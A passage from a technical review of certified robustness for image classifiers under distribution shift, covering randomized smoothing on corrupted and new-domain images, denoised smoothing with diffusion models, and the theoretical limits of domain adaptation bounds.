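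Adapting the classifier to the corrupted images did not help. Sun, Mehra and colleagues tried two standard methods that need no labels. The first recomputes the network's internal averages on the new images, and the second also adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident. The ACR of the Gaussian-trained classifier fell from 0.363 to 0.356 with the first method and 0.357 with the second.

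### Benchmarks that favour some frequencies

A method's average score over 15 corruptions depends on which corruptions are chosen. AutoAugment, a widely used scheme for generating training images, scores higher than plain Gaussian training on CIFAR-10-C (0.372 against 0.363) but lower on the second collection (0.304 against 0.314). Sun, Mehra and colleagues attribute this mainly to overlap between AutoAugment's image edits and the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. On the ImageNet version of the benchmark, Gaussian training with a consistency penalty has a slightly higher average than AugMix, another such scheme, with a similar penalty. AugMix does better on the low-frequency corruptions, so a benchmark with more weather and less noise would have reversed the ranking.

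They therefore built a further benchmark of 192 test sets, covering 16 central frequencies, four degrees of spread around them and three disturbance sizes (Euclidean lengths of 8, 10 and 12). FourierMix beats AugMix by 11.8% on average on this benchmark when both use the same two-level penalty. This is weaker evidence than the result on the second collection, because the same team designed both the benchmark and FourierMix around the idea of covering the whole spectrum.

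Neither FourierMix nor the method of Jeong and colleagues is backed by a theorem about corrupted images in general, so a developer who expects sleet or a dirty lens would have to collect labelled examples and measure again. Proofs that cover a whole type of change exist only for a named transformation, such as a rotation, or for a set of changes learned from examples, as in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020).

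## Certificates carried to new art styles and a new hospital

Certified classifiers did badly on reversed colours and in fog, but some other changes of domain harmed them much less. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained smoothed classifiers on several domains and certified them on a held-out domain. They concluded that a considerable part of the certified robustness carries over. For pixel noise, the average certified radius was only about 6% lower on an unseen art style than on the training styles. This figure may overstate how much robustness carried over, because it is unclear whether the average includes misclassified images.

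### Three styles for training and one for testing

Most of the study uses PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches that show the same classes of object. A classifier trains on three styles, and the fourth is the target. Each style is the target in turn, and the main results are averages over the four targets.

Alhamoud and colleagues used ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, and ViT-Base, a more recent transformer, as base classifiers. The ResNet-50 started from weights learned on ImageNet photographs, as is usual on this benchmark. For pixel noise, they followed the procedure of Cohen and colleagues, with 100,000 noise samples per image.

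They also certified the classifiers against five deformations: rotation, translation, scaling, general affine maps (which include shearing) and smooth ripples. A certificate for pixel noise is of little use here, because even a small rotation changes many pixel values at once. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2021), in *DeformRS*, solved this problem by adding the noise to the parameters of the deformation. For rotation, the method works as follows:

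1. Choose a largest angle λ and draw random angles uniformly between −λ and λ.
2. Rotate the image by each angle, interpolating between pixels, and classify the results.
3. From the votes, compute a lower bound p_A on the top class's share and an upper bound p_B on the runner-up's share.
4. Certify every rotation up to R = λ(p_A − p_B).

The formula follows from the overlap between two ranges of angles. Turning the image by an angle ξ shifts the range, which is 2λ wide, by ξ, so at most a share |ξ|/(2λ) of the votes can change. The top class can lose at most this share and the runner-up can gain at most the same, so the top class stays ahead as long as |ξ| is less than λ(p_A − p_B). With λ = 30°, p_A = 0.95 and p_B = 0.05, the certificate covers rotations of less than 27°.

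Scaling also has one parameter and uses uniform noise. Translation has two parameters, an affine map has six, and a ripple has eight. Alfarra and colleagues use Gaussian noise for these three. The radius then comes from the same two-share formula as for pixel noise, but it limits the change in the parameters rather than in the pixels.

Large deformations can be certified when they are described by few parameters. Alfarra and colleagues also certified against every possible displacement of every pixel, and reached 60% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2 pixels. On that scale, shifting a whole 32 by 32 image by one pixel has a length of 32, because all 1,024 pixels move. The same shift has a length of 1 under the translation certificate, which gave at least 80% certified accuracy for shifts of 8 pixels.

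These certificates cover only a change in the angle or other parameter applied to the original image. If someone rotates a picture and submits the saved copy, the pixels are interpolated twice, which the proof does not cover. None of the five deformations turns a photograph into a cartoon. Each image in a new style needs a new certificate, and the study measures how many images get both a large certificate and the correct label.

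### How much stability carried over

Certified radii depend on how stable a network's answers are under noise, so Alhamoud and colleagues tested whether stability learned on three styles extends to the fourth. They compared networks trained on noisy or deformed images with networks that were not. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the strongest level of each type of noise or deformation, averaged over four training runs. The last two columns give the gains from training on noisy or deformed images, in percentage points.

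| Change to the test images | Source, trained without it | Source, trained with it | Target, trained without it | Target, trained with it | Gain on source | Gain on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 23.6 | 86.4 | 21.2 | 68.7 | 62.8 | 47.5 |
| Ripples | 19.4 | 61.7 | 16.9 | 37.1 | 42.3 | 20.2 |
| Affine maps | 36.0 | 63.5 | 28.4 | 42.1 | 27.5 | 13.8 |
| Rotation | 69.0 | 89.3 | 57.8 | 62.1 | 20.3 | 4.3 |
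| Translation | 77.9 | 84.9 | 65.4 | 66.7 | 7.1 | 1.3 |
| Scaling | 85.7 | 90.8 | 72.3 | 74.0 | 5.0 | 1.7 |

About three quarters of the gain in stability under pixel noise remains on the unseen style, compared with about half for ripples and affine maps and only a fifth for strong rotations. More of the gain remains for milder rotations. One level down, it is 15 points on the source and 9 on the target. The 6% loss of radius thus comes from pixel noise, the kind of perturbation for which stability transfers best.

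ViT-Base had a higher average radius than ResNet-50 on the unseen styles, both for pixel noise and for every deformation. It also did better on the source styles, so this is evidence that a stronger network raises certified robustness in general, but not necessarily that it narrows the gap between domains. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the transformer design from that of network size.

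### An unseen hospital

Camelyon17 is a tumour-detection dataset of microscope images of tissue from five hospitals. Alhamoud and colleagues trained on four hospitals and certified on the fifth. For pixel noise, they report a drop in certified accuracy about four times as large as on PACS. If they mean the 6% drop on PACS, the drop on Camelyon17 is about a quarter.

The radii for rotation, however, hardly changed at the new hospital. Tissue under a microscope has no right way up, so a rotated image looks much like the others in the collection.

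The study's experiments with adversarial training suggest why the new hospital was a problem. The networks in these experiments have no certificates. Alhamoud and colleagues attacked them with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, which could change each pixel value by up to 2 steps out of 255. The table gives the percentage accuracy of networks trained on a mixture of clean images and adversarial examples. TerraIncognita contains photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras, and each camera location is a domain.

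| Collection | Clean images, source | Clean images, target | Under attack, source | Under attack, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 92.8 | 75.3 | 76.0 | 56.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.3 | 91.4 | 83.3 | 61.0 |
| TerraIncognita | 71.6 | 27.5 | 52.9 | 4.0 |

At the new hospital, accuracy on clean images fell by 4 points, but accuracy under attack fell by 22. The network still recognised most tumours, but small perturbations changed its answer more often. The smoothed classifiers may have lost certified accuracy for the same reason. A hospital that checked only accuracy on clean images would have missed most of this loss.

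On TerraIncognita, robustness nearly disappeared at the unseen camera location. Even among the images the network classified correctly there, only 14% withstood the attack, compared with 74% at the source locations. The dataset itself is part of the difficulty, since the accuracy of a network without adversarial training also fell from 86.7% to 44.1% on clean images. Alhamoud and colleagues certified classifiers only on PACS and Camelyon17, so their encouraging results do not cover the dataset on which adversarial training failed.

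They did find that, in all five collections they tested, whichever of two adversarial training methods was more robust on the source was also more robust on the target. *OODRobustBench* (2024), a later and larger study of robustness without certificates, also found a strong correlation between robustness on familiar data and on shifted data, but concluded that robustness generalises poorly. A developer may therefore be able to rank methods on source data and still overestimate how well the best one will do elsewhere.

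### Visual similarity as a predictor

Alhamoud and colleagues tried to predict the loss of radius from how different the unlabelled target images look from the source images, which they measured with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the means and covariances of the features that a trained network extracts from two collections of images. A larger FID means that the collections differ more. The team also used R-FID, a variant with a more robust feature network.

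Neither FID nor R-FID predicted how much the radius would shrink. Photographs were farthest from the other three styles, with an FID of 34.3 and an R-FID of 87.7, yet certified accuracy carried over best to photographs. For translation, the average radius was 0.1 higher on unseen photographs than on the training styles.

A likely explanation is that photographs were not really new to the network, which had started from ImageNet weights. Photographs may also simply be easier to classify than sketches. FID measures neither. It also doesn't use the labels, so it could be small when a familiar cue comes to indicate a different class. Reversing the colours in Coloured MNIST, for example, still leaves half the digits red and half green. Four target styles are too few to rule out a weak relationship between FID and the loss of radius, but the result for photographs shows that FID is unsafe as a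 warning signal.

### Whether the average includes the errors

Alhamoud and colleagues say they report the average certified radius "of correctly classified samples", following *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020). But Zhai and colleagues count wrong predictions as zero, which does not obviously match that description. Taken literally, the phrase means an average over correct predictions alone, which would not fall if the classifier made more mistakes but kept the same radii on the rest.

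The accuracy figures make it less likely that the average radius counts errors as zero. For networks trained with noise, accuracy on images with noise of σ = 0.25 was 91.4% on the source styles and 75.1% on the target, a relative fall of 18%. If errors counted as zero, the mean radius among correct predictions would have had to rise by about 14% for the average radius to fall by only 6%. Such a rise is possible, and one seems to have occurred on the reversed colours. But it would be surprising on drawings in an unfamiliar style, which should make the vote less decisive.

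The numbers fit together more naturally if the average leaves out errors. In that case, the mean radius among correct predictions fell by 6%. Accuracy fell by about 18%, so an average that counted errors as zero would have fallen by about 23%. This estimate is rough because accuracy on single noisy images differs from the smoothed classifier's accuracy.

There is also evidence for the other reading. The averages appear alongside plots of certified accuracy against radius, and Zhai and colleagues point out that the area under such a curve equals the average radius when errors are counted as zero. The literal reading still seems more likely, but the paper does not confirm either one.

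At each radius, the plots show the best certified accuracy over all the noise levels that Alhamoud and colleagues tried, so there may be no single classifier that achieves the whole curve. In the CIFAR-10 results of Zhai and colleagues, a classifier with σ = 0.25 has a certified accuracy of 75% at radius 0 and 0% at radius 1, while one with σ = 0.5 has 65% and 23%. A curve showing the better result at each radius would show 75% and 23%, but neither classifier achieves both.

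Such a curve can also make the gap between domains look smaller. Suppose a developer picks the noise level that works best on the source at some radius. If another noise level works better on the target, the target curve uses that one, but the developer can't identify it without labelled target images, which they don't have. The gap between the curves can therefore be smaller than the developer's actual loss, but never larger.

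### Why the measurements differ

Some of the disagreement with the fog and blur measurements disappears once the averages are comparable. If errors count as zero, the estimated fall in average radius on PACS is about 23%. This is close to the 26% reduction that Jeong and colleagues measured for the strongest blurs and distortions, though well below the 55% for the low-frequency group, which includes fog. If the 6% already includes the errors, the change of style was about as harmful as the strongest camera noise and JPEG compression, which reduced the average radius by 8%. Either way, the loss from a new art style is within the range of losses from ordinary corruptions.

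The 21% accuracy that Qiao and colleagues measured on the reversed colours is far outside this range, probably mainly because the kind of shift is different. A cartoon dog still has the shape of a dog, and the cartoon style, unlike the reversed colours, is not associated with another class.

Training on several domains probably helped on PACS. Fur texture helps identify a dog in a photograph but is missing from most sketches, so training on both encourages a network to learn shapes as well. The coloured digits also came from two training domains, but colour predicted the label in the same direction in both. The number of source domains therefore seems to matter less than whether the unreliable cue varies between them.

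The ImageNet weights may also help, especially when photographs are the target. They are unlikely to protect against every shift, since Sun, Mehra and colleagues found that a smoothed classifier trained on ImageNet itself lost almost all of its certified robustness in fog. Averaging over the four target styles may make the result look better, because a gain on photographs offsets losses on the other styles. None of these studies varied the kind of shift, the source domains and the starting weights one at a time, so the size of each effect is unknown.

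### Figures for a fair report

Practitioners lack clear criteria for evaluating certification schemes, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue in *Position*. For a new domain with labelled test images, the following figures would prevent most of the confusion described above:

- the smoothed classifier's accuracy and its rate of abstention, on the source and on each target domain separately;
- certified accuracy at several fixed radii, from one classifier whose noise level the developer chose on source data;
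- the mean radius over correct predictions, and the average over all images with errors at zero;
- the share of images that have a certificate for the wrong class, at the same radii;
- the numbers of test images, noise samples and training runs, with margins of error.

Together, the first two items show whether a failure comes from a wrong label or a small radius. In the CIFAR-10 results of Zhai and colleagues for Gaussian training at σ = 0.25, 57% of the images fail at radius 0.5. The classifier does not give the correct label for 25% of the images, and for the other 32% the label is correct but the radius is too small. A developer could use the same division on a target domain to decide whether to work on recognition or on stability under noise.

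Sun and colleagues recommend replacing the average radius with the full distribution of votes, meaning the share of noisy copies of each test image that the base classifier labels correctly. They surveyed ten papers that claimed the best results so far with newly designed or tuned classifiers, and found that seven based the claim on the average radius alone, without better certified accuracy at every radius. Readers can work out certified accuracy at any radius from the distribution of votes, but it does not show how the incorrect votes are divided among the other classes. If the correct class gets hardly any votes, the rest may be spread over several classes, so that the smoothed classifier abstains, or they may all go to one wrong class, so that it certifies a wrong label with a large radius.

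## Smoothing with a pretrained denoiser

The smoothed classifiers in the fog, art-style and hospital experiments all had to be trained on noisy images. Denoised smoothing avoids this by putting a noise remover in front of an ordinary classifier. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise. They combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier and, without further training, reached 71.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5, compared with the previous best of 57%. Researchers still build on the method, as Sun and colleagues did for *Dual Randomized Smoothing*.

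### From noisy copies to a certificate

A diffusion model learns from images with many different amounts of noise. For a clean image x and a time step t, the training procedure computes √αₜ·x + √(1 − αₜ)·ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 and αₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. The network learns to estimate ε. Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image, so the two kinds of noisy image match only after rescaling. The full procedure is:

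1. Find the time step at which (1 − αₜ)/αₜ = σ².
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image and multiply the result by √αₜ.
3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the noise, subtract the estimate and undo the scaling.
4. Classify the denoised image with the ordinary classifier.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 10,000 or more noisy copies and compute the radius from the votes as usual.

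Diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, which doubles all distances. A σ of 0.25 on the usual scale therefore becomes 0.5, and the matching αₜ is 0.8.

Image generators normally remove noise in hundreds of small steps, adding a little fresh noise each time. Carlini and colleagues found that using many steps produces sharp pictures with invented details, whereas a single step produces blurry pictures that are mostly faithful to the original. The single step is also much faster.

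The certificate holds however badly the denoiser D works, because smoothing allows any base classifier, and here the base classifier is f(z) = h(D(z)), where h is the ordinary classifier. The denoiser's mistakes change the votes, and the radius is computed from those votes. The only conditions are that D is fixed in advance and that its only input is the noisy copy.

Two mismatches can make the certified label wrong. Denoised images differ from the clean images the classifier was trained on, even when the test images come from the source domain. And if the test images come from a domain the denoiser was not trained on, it may replace features specific to that domain with features common in its training data.

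### Denoising errors on familiar images

Hedayatnia and colleagues write the denoised image as

x̂ = x + σ(ε − ε̂),

where ε̂ is the denoiser's estimate of the noise. A perfect estimate would restore x exactly. Any error stays in the image, multiplied by σ. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the original and the denoised version grew steadily with σ, both in pixel values and on a measure of perceptual similarity.

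The simplest remedy is to continue training the classifier on denoised images. When Carlini and colleagues did this with a network trained only on CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 55.7% to 63.8%. A larger network with more varied training data reached 63.0% without this extra training, probably because it was less affected by flaws in the denoised images.

Hedayatnia and colleagues argue that random noise rarely produces the denoiser's worst errors, so they search for noise that does:

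1. Draw random noise ε, add it to a training image, denoise the result and compute the classifier's loss for the true label.
2. Move every component of ε by a small fixed step (0.1 on CIFAR-10) in the direction that increases the loss.
3. Denoise the image again with the altered noise and train the classifier to give the true label.

The denoiser itself does not change. The search can take several steps, but one was enough for the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results.

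This procedure is closer to ordinary adversarial training than its description suggests, because changing the noise by Δ has the same effect on the noisy image as changing the original image by σΔ. At σ = 0.25, a noise step of 0.1 is equivalent to changing each pixel value by 0.025, or about 6/255. SmoothAdv, which trains on adversarial examples without a denoiser, also raises certified accuracy. Some of the gain may therefore come from adversarial training in general and not from correcting the denoiser's errors, and the experiments do not separate the two effects.

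Each cell in the table gives three certified accuracies, in per cent: for the off-the-shelf classifier, for one trained further on denoised images with random noise, and for one trained further with adversarial noise. With 10,000 samples, no radius above 1.6 can be certified at σ = 0.5.

| Data set | σ | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 94.2 / 95.0 / 96.0 | 92.4 / 93.6 / 94.6 | 90.4 / 91.2 / 92.8 | 86.6 / 87.8 / 87.2 | – |
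| MNIST | 1.0 | 93.8 / 93.8 / 95.2 | 92.4 / 92.4 / 93.6 | 90.0 / 89.8 / 90.6 | 87.6 / 86.2 / 87.2 | 83.0 / 82.6 / 84.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 62.0 / 72.8 / 75.2 | 39.8 / 55.8 / 62.8 | 23.0 / 42.8 / 46.6 | 9.0 / 26.8 / 32.0 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 38.6 / 61.6 / 60.0 | 26.8 / 48.6 / 49.0 | 15.6 / 37.6 / 42.2 | 8.8 / 30.2 / 36.0 | 3.6 / 23.0 / 27.2 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 73 / 76 / 79 | 62 / 68 / 74 | 54 / 59 / 64 | 40 / 49 / 56 | – |
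| ImageNet | 1.0 | 59 / 67 / 68 | 54 / 62 / 60 | 47 / 53 / 57 | 37 / 47 / 49 | 30 / 39 / 40 |

At radius 3, the three ImageNet figures are 13%, 22% and 29%.

On CIFAR-10, the first mismatch removes about half of the certified accuracy that the off-the-shelf classifier could have had at radius 1. Random noise alone recovers most of this loss. Adversarial noise adds a few points, with larger gains at large radii than at small ones. The loss on MNIST was small.

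The advantage of adversarial over random noise is less certain. Each CIFAR-10 figure comes from 500 images and could be off by about four points. Each ImageNet figure comes from only 100 images. Adversarial noise does better in 24 of the 27 cells, but cells in the same row describe the same classifiers, so they are not independent evidence.

The average certified radii in the same paper need correcting. For ImageNet at σ = 0.5, Hedayatnia and colleagues report an average of 1.367 and 79% accuracy after adversarial training. If this average counted errors as zero, as their formula requires, the mean radius for correct predictions would be 1.73, above the maximum of 1.6, so the reported average must leave errors out. Counting them as zero gives averages of about 0.91 for the off-the-shelf classifier, 1.00 with random noise and 1.08 with adversarial noise.

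### Images from a domain the denoiser has not learned

The single-step denoiser estimates the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, judging by its training data. Suppose that some feature of the training images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ. If a new image has the value a for this feature, the ideal denoiser turns it, on average over the noise, into

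μ + (a − μ)·τ²/(τ² + σ²).

At σ = 0.25, a feature with τ = 1 keeps 94% of its deviation from the mean, while one with τ = 0.1 keeps only 14%. The denoiser thus preserves kinds of variation that were common in training and largely erases rare ones, which may include the texture of a new drawing style or a new hospital's stain. Real images form clusters around kinds of object rather than following a single bell curve, so a denoiser may also move an unfamiliar object towards the wrong cluster.

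A denoised classifier can certify wrong labels even without domain shift. In *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Jeong and Shin (2023) tested one on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1. No class got more than half the votes on 43.8% of the images, and a wrong class won a majority on another 7.6%. A majority is enough for a certificate, so nearly 14% of the certified labels were wrong. Jeong and Shin suggest that the denoiser sometimes relies on the background and draws the object that usually goes with it.

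Trying high noise first and moving to lower noise when no class had a majority reduced the first group of errors to 5.0%. But it raised the share of images with a majority for a wrong class to 14.5%, since each additional vote is another chance for a wrong class to win a majority. Training the denoiser further, with a penalty when two noisy copies of an image lead to the same wrong label, lowered that share to 11.4%.

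Evidence about unfamiliar colours comes from purifiers, which use a denoiser to remove an attack but give no certificate. In *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, Chen and Lu (2025) recoloured ImageNet photographs to match the palettes of 20 other photographs. Three diffusion purifiers lost about twice as much accuracy on the recoloured images as Chen and Lu's own non-diffusion purifier. They attribute this to training, since developers often train classifiers on recoloured and rotated images but avoid doing so with diffusion models, which would then generate unnatural pictures.

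Chen and Lu's experiments with swapped data sets fit this explanation less well. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, a purifier trained on the same data set gave 62.0% accuracy on clean images and 61.2% under attack. A purifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave 81.0% on clean images and 40.0% under attack, while the classifier alone had 81.7% on clean images. If the CIFAR-10 purifier had redrawn the images as CIFAR-10 objects, accuracy on clean images should have fallen. It seems to have left both the images and the attacks largely intact, a result Chen and Lu do not explain. The accuracies under attack are probably too high, because the attacks were not designed to get past the purifier.

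### The nearest measurements of a smoothed classifier

Jeong and Shin tested denoised smoothing on unfamiliar images but reported only what they call empirical accuracy, which uses an ordinary classifier's label whenever the smoothed classifier abstains. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet objects, the empirical accuracy at σ = 1 was 64.3%, compared with 77.2% on ordinary photographs. The smoothed classifier alone was right on only 30.6% of the ordinary photographs, so more than half of the 77.2% came from the ordinary classifier. That share may be larger on ImageNet-R.

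Their results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images are more informative, because the ordinary classifier was almost always right. In fog, the smoothed classifier's empirical accuracy at σ = 0.5 was 78.9%, an error of 21.1%. The ordinary classifier was wrong on only 3.0% of the foggy images, so abstentions can account for at most 3 points of this error. The smoothed classifier must therefore have returned a wrong label, rather than abstaining, on at least 18% of these images. The same calculation gives at least 22% at reduced contrast and at least 9% on clean images.

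Without a denoiser, fog seemed mainly to split the vote, which an operator could notice. These figures suggest that with a denoiser, many failures are decisive votes for a wrong class. This may be partly because fog and low contrast make the smoothing noise stronger relative to the image, but doubling the noise on clean images raised the total error only from 11.2% to 12.7%.

It is unclear whether a denoiser makes accuracy drop more on new data. Jeong and Shin compared a classifier that used a denoiser with one of the same design trained on noisy images. At σ = 0.25, both had an empirical accuracy of about 93% on the original CIFAR-10 test set and about 88% to 89% on the corrupted images. On CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 new images collected to resemble the original test set, the classifier with the denoiser fell to 67.6% and the one without it only to 76.7%. The classifier with the denoiser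 was also less accurate at σ = 0.5 (64.3% against 71.0%), but it was more accurate at σ = 1 (73.0% against 68.3%).

### Certificates for foundation models

Foundation models are large networks that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. CLIP, for example, learned from pairs of images and captions and can classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) points out that this makes certification difficult in practice, because users can create a new classifier just by writing new descriptions, and each new classifier needs its own certificates.

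*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) reports certified results on ImageNet for two such models without retraining them. CLIP had 95.9% accuracy on clean images and an average certified radius of 0.82, and a related model, EVA-CLIP, had 96.6% and 0.91. The task was probably easier than the usual 1,000-class one, since the CLIP classifier that Jeong and Shin trained specifically for ImageNet reached only 85.2%.

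Other certificates for these models cover different risks. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) certifies against tampering with the few labelled examples used to adapt a model to a new task. With a diffusion denoiser, their method had 48% certified accuracy on one image collection when an attacker could slightly alter seven examples, while earlier methods had none. The guarantee does not cover changes to the test image. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing to models that write text about an image, but finding suitable noise for written prompts remains an open problem.

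None of this work measures certified accuracy on a domain that the denoiser was not trained on, and no other work published in 2025 or 2026 seems to do so. For foundation models, it is hard to say which domains are new, because their training data include so many kinds of image.

### An experiment that would measure the second mismatch

The microscope images in Camelyon17 would be suitable, because the shift between hospitals is realistic and a denoiser can learn from unlabelled slides. A research team could train one denoiser on images from four of the hospitals and another on images from the fifth, using the same number of images for each. They would train a single classifier on labelled images from all five, so that no hospital is new to it. With each denoiser, they would certify 1,000 fresh images from the four hospitals and 1,000 from the fifth, at the same σ.

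The first mismatch would affect all four combinations. If each denoiser did worse on the hospitals it was not trained on than the other denoiser did on the same images, the difference would measure the second mismatch. The team should record abstentions and certificates for the wrong class as well as certified accuracy. Repeating the test with a classifier trained on only the first four hospitals would show the total loss to expect at the fifth.

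With 10,000 noise samples, Jeong and Shin needed about 10 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 5 minutes for an ImageNet image. On similar hardware, the 4,000 certifications in the main experiment would take between about 11 and 330 hours, plus the time to train the denoisers.

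## Why source data alone cannot certify an unseen domain

All the measurements so far used labelled images from the target domain. A developer who has labels only from the source cannot make up for the missing target labels with more source images, a better training method or a larger certified radius. A simplified version of the coloured digits shows why.

In the source, every low digit is green, every high digit is red and every label is correct. Two possible targets, A and B, contain the same images, half of them low digits in red and half high digits in green. The label follows the shape in A and the colour in B.

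| Image | Label in the source | Label in target A | Label in target B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low digit, green | low | does not occur | does not occur |
| High digit, red | high | does not occur | does not occur |
| Low digit, red | does not occur | low | high |
| High digit, green | does not occur | high | low |

Target B looks absurd only because people already know what a low digit is. The source data does not contain that knowledge. A shape rule and a colour rule both classify every source image correctly, so more source images would not separate them. Unlabelled target images would not help either, since A and B contain the same images. Training on features that stay predictive across domains cannot rule out colour if colour always predicts the correct label in every source domain.

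Targets A and B give each image opposite labels, so any classifier that chooses between the two labels is right about each image in exactly one target. Its error rates on A and B therefore add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or higher. Random guessing would do no worse in the worst case. With more than two classes, a classifier can be wrong about an image in both targets, so the errors add up to at least 100%.

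A certified radius does not change this. The radii are the same in both targets, and at any radius r, the certified accuracies on A and B add up to the share of images with a radius of at least r, which cannot exceed 100%.

Even a very large certified radius would not help. A green 3 that covers 100 pixels moves a distance of √200, or about 14, when it turns red. A certificate with that radius would require the classifier to give the red 3 the same label as the green one. The classifier would then be labeling by shape, which is correct for all of A but wrong for all of B.

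*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a general version of this argument. Two targets can agree with everything in the source and differ only in a region that the source does not cover, so no method that uses source data alone can guarantee a low error on both. If that region holds 20% of the target images, the two-class argument shows that any classifier has an error of at least 10% on one of the targets.

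### The three terms of the adaptation bound

Guarantees for a new domain therefore need a term for what the source data leave open. The best-known bound comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For every two-class classifier h in a chosen class H, such as all linear classifiers,

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½·d(S, T) + λ.

The first term is the error of h on the source. The second, ½·d(S, T), measures how much the two domains differ with respect to H. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on source images and how often they disagree on target images. The third term, λ, is the smallest value of err_S(h*) + err_T(h*) over all classifiers h* in H.

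The proof takes three steps:

1. On the target, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with h* or where h* is wrong.
2. Moving from the target to the source changes how often h and h* disagree by at most ½·d(S, T).
3. On the source, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

Adding up these quantities gives the bound.

In the digit example, suppose H contains the shape rule and the colour rule. They never disagree on the source but always disagree on the target, so the second term, the divergence, is 100% and the bound is vacuous. λ is zero for both targets, because shape works on the source and A, and colour works on the source and B. If the developer allows only the shape rule and its exact opposite, the divergence falls to zero, and λ remains zero for A but becomes 100% for B. The smaller class therefore eliminates the divergence, which the developer can estimate,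 but makes λ, which they cannot estimate, depend on the target.

Estimating the source error requires only labelled source images. Estimating the divergence requires unlabelled images from both domains, which a developer can use to train a classifier to tell the domains apart. Estimating λ requires target labels. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues point out that a developer with enough target labels to estimate λ would not need to adapt a source classifier. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes such a non-estimable term as apparently inevitable in the bounds it covers.

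Even the second term is hard to estimate well enough for a guarantee. With m unlabelled examples from each domain, the bound needs an extra allowance for sampling error of

4·√((2v·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m),

where v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues tested their theory on product reviews with linear classifiers, for which v was 1,601. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews per domain and δ = 0.05, the allowance is about 9.7, although an error cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 100 million reviews from each domain. They left the allowance out and used the bound to predict the shape of the error curves, which it did fairly well.

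### Certified error in place of error

The certified error at radius r is 100% minus the certified accuracy. It includes images with too small a radius and images with a wrong label, so

certified error on the target ≤ share of target images with a radius below r + err_T(g),

where g is the certified classifier. The developer can measure the first part on unlabelled target images. If 20% of them have too small a radius and some other argument limits the label error to 15%, the certified accuracy is at least 65%. The label error still needs a bound of its own, and if that bound is the one above, λ comes with it.

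Other researchers have extended the bound to robust error, which is the share of images that some permitted perturbation can turn into a mistake. *DART* (Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2024) keeps the ordinary source error but computes the other two terms for the worst possible perturbation of the target images. The joint error, λ, still requires target labels and may be larger than before. *TAROT* (Yang, Lee and Kim, 2025) uses a loss that also penalizes small margins and a divergence that depends on the particular classifier. Its bound adds a term that grows with the classifier's local Lipschitz constant on the target, but it still includes λ. Both teams used their bounds to design training methods, which improved measured robustness without certifying it.

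### Assumptions that are too weak

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) showed that no learning algorithm can, in general, avoid the divergence or λ. In the paper's setting, a learner receives any number of labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples. It succeeds if, with high probability, its target error is close to that of the best classifier in H. The paper considered the assumptions of covariate shift, a small divergence and a small λ.

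Covariate shift and a small λ do not guarantee low error on the target domain, even for classifiers as simple as thresholds on a line, which label everything below some point 1 and everything above it 0. The theorem that shows this applies to any class of classifiers for which, on some set of inputs, the regions labelled 1 are nested inside one another and there are more than two different regions. For any ε above zero, there are a source distribution and a distribution of target inputs such that, for every learner and every sample size, some labelling of the target satisfies covariate shift and keeps λ below ε, yet gives the learner an error of at least 50% with probability at least one half.

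Covariate shift and a small divergence are not enough either if the VC dimension of H is much smaller than the number of possible inputs. The proof places the source inputs, all labeled 0, at the odd multiples of a tiny step on a line, and the target inputs at the even multiples. Every interval contains almost the same share of each domain, so the divergence measured with threshold classifiers is almost zero. The target labels could be all 0 or all 1, and covariate shift would hold either way because no input occurs in both domains.

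A small divergence and a small λ together are sufficient, by the bound above, and covariate shift then adds nothing.

The example on the line also contradicts a recent theorem. *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde et al., 2026) states that under covariate shift the target loss is at most the source loss plus ρL, where ρ is the Wasserstein distance between the inputs of the two domains and L limits how fast the loss can change as the classifier's input changes. For a classifier that always answers 0, L and the source loss are both zero, so the theorem implies a target loss of zero. But if all the target labels are 1, the classifier is wrong every time. The proof compares the loss at two inputs as if their labels followed the same distribution. It needs a further assumption that labels change slowly from one input to the next.

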